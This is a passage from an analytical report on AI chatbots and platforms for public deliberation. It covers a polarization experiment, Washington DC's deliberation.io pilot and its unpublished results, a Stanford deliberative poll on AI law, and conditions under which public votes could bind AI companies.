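In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied how people see their political opponents, whereas the Socratic chatbot was meant to change how people thought about their own position. In September 2025, 1,983 US adults each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The baseline was a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them.

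Talking with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them changed people's views of the parties the most. The gap between how warmly they felt toward the two parties shrank by 5.3 points, or 11 percent of its original average, and the gap they perceived between the parties on the issue shrank by 9.6 points, or 19 percent. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the two gaps by 3.1 and 4.6 points. But the warmth gap shrank mainly because people liked their own party less, which counts as lower polarization but is not much of a gain in mutual respect. People's own positions on the issue did not change.

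At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, and all but one of the effects had disappeared. People who had talked with a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still thought their party was further from their own view. The study doesn't contradict Enríquez's, because its chatbots took sides and it found no change in opinions that could fade. But both studies suggest that a city should not expect one conversation with a chatbot to have a lasting effect. If residents talked with one just before a vote, the result might reflect opinions that some would no longer hold a month later.

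People were less satisfied with the conversations that challenged their expectations, even though objective measures of the discussion held steady or improved. Tsai and Pentland want platforms to make people enjoy taking part, but people may not come back for the most useful conversations.

### Flanigan's objection to faster consensus

Tsai's principle that AI should augment human participation without replacing it partly answers Bailey Flanigan's worry that faster consensus sacrifices democratic ritual. That worry hardly applies to a Socratic chatbot, which adds a step to the decision and makes people explain themselves, but it applies much more to software that writes the consensus.

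Enríquez and colleagues similarly say that deliberation is inherently slow, and that AI should make it easier to get information without trying to shorten the work of weighing other views. They also distinguish software that finds agreement among comments people have written from software that writes statements for people to agree on, which risks replacing deliberation. Face of the Crowd avoids that risk, but Dynamic Deliberation may not, since its AI writes the statements. Participants can vote them down, but they are still reacting to the AI's draft, and an idea that the AI leaves out may never come to a vote.

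The reply is weaker for things people do together. At a town meeting, someone who loses a vote has at least seen her neighbors listen to her reasons. If she gives her best reasons to a chatbot, her neighbors may never hear them. Organizers could reduce this loss by using the chatbot to prepare people for a meeting, then having them discuss and draft in person.

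## Washington, DC: asking residents about AI policy

In July 2025 Washington, DC, became the first US city to use deliberation.io, and it chose AI as the subject. Lula Chen, the research director of Tsai's lab, coordinated the pilot with the city. Much of the residents' discussion was about how AI could improve city services, a narrower subject than how governments should control AI.

### From the mayor's order to the listening session

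Mayor Muriel Bowser signed an order on AI in February 2024. Before a city agency deploys an AI tool, it must check the tool against six values: clear benefit to residents, safety and equity, accountability, transparency, sustainability, and privacy and cybersecurity. It must also document the review and explain how humans will remain accountable for the tool's decisions, according to *DC's AI Values*, a page by the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer (OCTO).

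The order created an advisory group, with members from outside the government, to hold public listening sessions on the city's use of AI. The mayor appoints the members and can remove them at any time. They can recommend changes to a tool if the mayor asks, but they can't block the tool.

The researchers from MIT and Stanford approached the city about using their platform. In March 2025 they began holding online and in-person discussions in Washington about AI in education. José Ramón Enríquez, who led the Stanford team, said the city government had big plans for technology but "doesn't know how the public feels" (The Stanford Daily, *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025).

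The city announced the pilot on July 1 in OCTO's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025). It promised that OCTO and the two university labs would analyze the data and share a report when the pilot ended. Depending on the results, the city planned to make the platform more widely available.

More than 100 residents took part in the listening session on July 15, discussing AI in groups of homeowners, renters, parents and caregivers, and students and working professionals. The D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer scheduled half an hour for these discussions, followed by speeches and demonstrations of deliberation.io and other software. The city asked each group how they would like AI "to enhance your experience accessing DC government services". A resident who wanted less AI in government would first have had to challenge the question's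 premise that AI should be used.

### The online question

On deliberation.io, the city asked a broader question: "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" Participants answered anonymously, voted on one another's comments and responded to follow-up questions that OCTO had written with the platform's team. These details come from StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, published about four months after the launch. StateScoop calls the question about AI innovation the platform's central one, but OCTO presented it as new in November, so the city's summary of the July session may include few or no answers to it.

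The wording makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who wants strict limits on AI might say that the city should do less to support innovation, but someone who opposes subsidies and wants no limits might say the same. Unless officials read the comments closely, they could count these two people as agreeing.

The platform did not verify that participants lived in Washington. Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, told StateScoop that this was desirable because the city also wanted to hear from commuters. Chen said most participants were residents and employees from across the city's eight wards, with some from Maryland and Virginia. Including commuters is reasonable, but the city would need to separate out their answers before describing the results as residents' views. The anonymous identity checks that Tsai has proposed could have let the city do this.

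Pentland told The Stanford Daily that the pilot was meant to gather opinions, teach people what AI can and can't do, and help the researchers design better platforms. Chen hoped future research would use real policy issues, so discussions would "feel like they have more stakes". By these accounts, the pilot was partly a test of the software, and for that purpose it mattered less whether the city changed its policies.

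### What residents asked for and what the city promised

In November, OCTO summarized the July session in slides for another *AI Public Listening Session* (2025). It concluded mainly that residents wanted "no wrong front door", meaning they could reach any service from one place without knowing which agency provided it. They also asked for plain language, accessible services and secure data.

According to the slides, this feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals. The plan was already more than a month old by the July session, so the session can't have been its source. Bowser had presented the budget on June 2, and Miller had described the investment to the city council on June 12, in testimony for the *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Oversight Hearing* (Miller, 2025). The money was to improve existing portals, build a new one for residents and launch a redesigned DC.gov.

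Residents could still have influenced the details. The table compares their requests with what Miller had described in June.

| Group | What the group asked for | Closest item in the June testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | An AI-powered profile of each property, covering taxes, permits, eligibility and maintenance | None |
| Parents and caregivers | A language model trained on city services to find suitable programs and help with registration | A shared portal for after-school and summer programs, with no mention of a language model |
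| Renters | One chatbot for rights, benefits and requests | A portal for residents, with no mention of a chatbot |
| Students and working professionals | One portal in several languages, available through several channels | A portal for residents, with no mention of languages |

If the city built the property profile and explained that homeowners had asked for it, that would be good evidence of residents' influence. Their agreement that government websites should be easier to use is much weaker evidence. It is still some evidence, because officials might have reconsidered if residents had said they would rather call a person. But nobody asked residents to choose between the portals and spending $4.5 million on more staff to answer the phones.

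The city launched a test version of the new DC.gov in June 2026. It planned to add AI-powered search and to collect residents' opinions over the summer through a survey and public events, according to MeriTalk. AI search was not in Miller's 2025 testimony, so the July session might have contributed to the plan, but a city might also add AI search to a new website in 2026 without consulting residents.

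In the November slides, OCTO committed to publishing the results and sharing a summary with the advisory group, using what it had learned to guide spending on AI and portals, expanding participation through deliberation.io, and basing all its uses of AI on the six values. The mayor's order had already required the last of these for almost two years.

### The missing report

The city and the universities promised a report in July 2025, but as of early December 2026 they are not known to have published it. The pilot is not known to have changed any city policy. The November slides contain themes and quotations, but no vote counts or measures of whether anyone's opinion changed.

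Later statements to the city council don't supply the missing information. The council asked OCTO for every study that OCTO had requested, prepared, presented or contracted for in the fiscal year that included the July session. OCTO answered in its *FY 2025-2026 Performance Oversight Response* (2026) that there were no formal studies. When asked how it gathered feedback from residents, OCTO described its digital literacy workshops and did not mention deliberation.io. Miller mentioned the platform in his February 2026 testimony for the *Fiscal Year 2025 & 2026 Performance Oversight Hearing* (Miller, 2026). He said residents "deserve voices in these decisions" but did not name any decision they had changed.

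An MIT GOV/LAB newsletter in early 2026 gave preliminary results from four experiments on the platform, but reported nothing about the Washington pilot except that it had taken place. The partners may be waiting for the pilot to end before reporting, since the city had set no end date by late 2025, but without a deadline residents can't tell whether the report is late.

The people who made the promises may also have left their posts before it appears. In April 2026, Bowser was due to leave office in nine months, as reported in Axios' *D.C. mayor pitches first budget drop since Great Recession* (2026). The terms of the advisory group's public members end on December 31, 2026. Bowser's successor could keep using the platform, but the pilot created no known duty to do so or to respond to what residents said.

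### A national deliberation on AI law

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which was much closer to AI governance. Participants discussed proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Topics included AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems.

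The lab used Deliberative Polling, a method in which people receive balanced information, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Researchers survey them before and after to see whether their opinions have changed. The lab compared 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

Washington had no control group, so even a full count of its votes would not show what effect the discussion had. Opinions can change for other reasons. If a scandal about automated hiring broke during the study, for example, people who had not deliberated might also become more favorable to regulation.

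The Colorado groups were small. If opinion was evenly split on a yes-or-no question and both groups were simple random samples, their final answers would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the national groups, the figure is about 9 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after could reveal smaller changes.

Stanford's participants gave opinions on what the law should require of companies, while Washington's mostly advised the city on its own services. But both were consultations, so lawmakers could ignore Stanford's participants as easily as Bowser could ignore the homeowners.

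Enríquez and colleagues report using deliberation.io with partners in the US and Ghana on topics that include AI in education, AI in digital services, human rights and governance reforms. They don't say which topics were covered in which country, and no results from Ghana are known so far.

### Would more citizen input change what governments do?

Daniel Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, doubts that better ways of collecting opinions will make governments much more responsive. In a Boston Review essay, *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, he accepts that politicians sometimes misunderstand what the public wants, but he thinks the deeper problem is the distribution of power. Where policymakers have no incentive to do what citizens ask, he argues, hearing from more citizens won't help much and may even make an unresponsive government look legitimate.

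Berliner counts Tsai and her MIT colleagues among the optimists and quotes their view that online platforms and generative AI offer "extraordinary new opportunities" for people to deliberate at scale. He does see a use for public input when officials want to learn about new problems or ideas, but whether AI helps depends on what they want to learn, because some comments make sense only to someone who knows the local context.

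Washington fits both parts of this argument. When a renter reports that she can't work out which agency handles her complaint, officials learn something useful and have little reason to resist fixing the problem. But the same budget included $3.7 million to modernize the city's public safety cameras, beginning with about 2,000 cloud-based surveillance cameras. Some residents might have objected to those cameras, but the July question was about access to services, so they had no natural place to say so.

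The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on deliberation, often among randomly selected citizens, and treats people as individuals who can set their interests aside. Democracy also depends on parties, movements and associations that compete for power over many years. People who lose one fight accept the result partly because they expect another chance to win. In their view, deliberation can supplement this competition but not replace it.

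One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the US. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of what was fair. They took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept. They kept meeting the same opponents, which gave them reasons to bargain. Washington's residents, by contrast, had half an hour together and were anonymous on the platform.

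Tsai would probably accept part of this, since she and Pentland also want to revive local engagement, and her research in China was about officials' incentives.

The best reply to Berliner comes from the work of Tsai's team on the platform, which can show citizens one another's views as well as inform officials. In the protest experiment by Pei and colleagues, people who saw the chart of everyone's positions became more willing to take political action. A renter who sees that most participants share her complaint may decide it is worth organizing a tenants' group, and officials who could ignore her comment might then have to deal with the group.

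Some evidence suggests that governments can also gain from responding. MIT GOV/LAB describes a study in Malawi in which citizens paid more taxes and trusted the government more after the government improved services they wanted, such as waste management. A government that needs the revenue has a reason to find out what people want and provide it.

Neither finding shows that officials will make concessions when they have something to lose. The protest experiment measured people's willingness to act, but they may never do so, especially if they can't contact each other after an anonymous discussion. The experiment on comment order even gives Berliner some support, since the order that made the process seem more legitimate gave participants no more power over the outcome.

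### What would bind an AI company

AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2025 Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute described an Industry-Wide Forum in which 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Meta worked with Stanford on similar forums about wearable AI devices, with 300 participants in the US and 250 in India, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

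In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) argue that the program implicitly treated public participation as a way to adjust one general-purpose model, which left little room for questions about the company's data or business model. The program also stalled briefly when OpenAI's board fired and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Moats and Ganguly conclude that public participation in AI should not happen through AI companies alone.

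For public input to bind a developer, the company would have to give up some control before it knew what the public would say. It would first have to name a decision it hadn't yet made, such as whether a chatbot should remember users' conversations by default. An independent body would need to write the question and select the participants, since a company that does both can avoid the subjects it least wants to discuss. The company would also have to give participants the relevant evidence, including unfavorable test results.

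The company would then have to commit to a rule for acting on the result. It might agree, for example, that if 60 percent of participants voted against default memory, the feature would stay off for two years. A promise to "consider" the vote would leave the company as free to decide as Washington's government was after the listening session. Someone outside the company would also need the power to enforce the rule, through a contract a court would uphold or a condition a regulator could impose, because otherwise new managers could drop it.

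The company would also have to decide who counts as the public. Washington could have limited its vote to people who live or work there, but a chatbot may have users in almost every country, and 500 people in the US and India can't speak for all of them. For many decisions, it would be more practical for each country to set its own rules through its legislature, after citizens deliberate on the proposals.

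Participants in a public vote on releasing a dangerous model should be able to stop a release that managers want, but their approval should not force the company to release a model that its own engineers consider unsafe.
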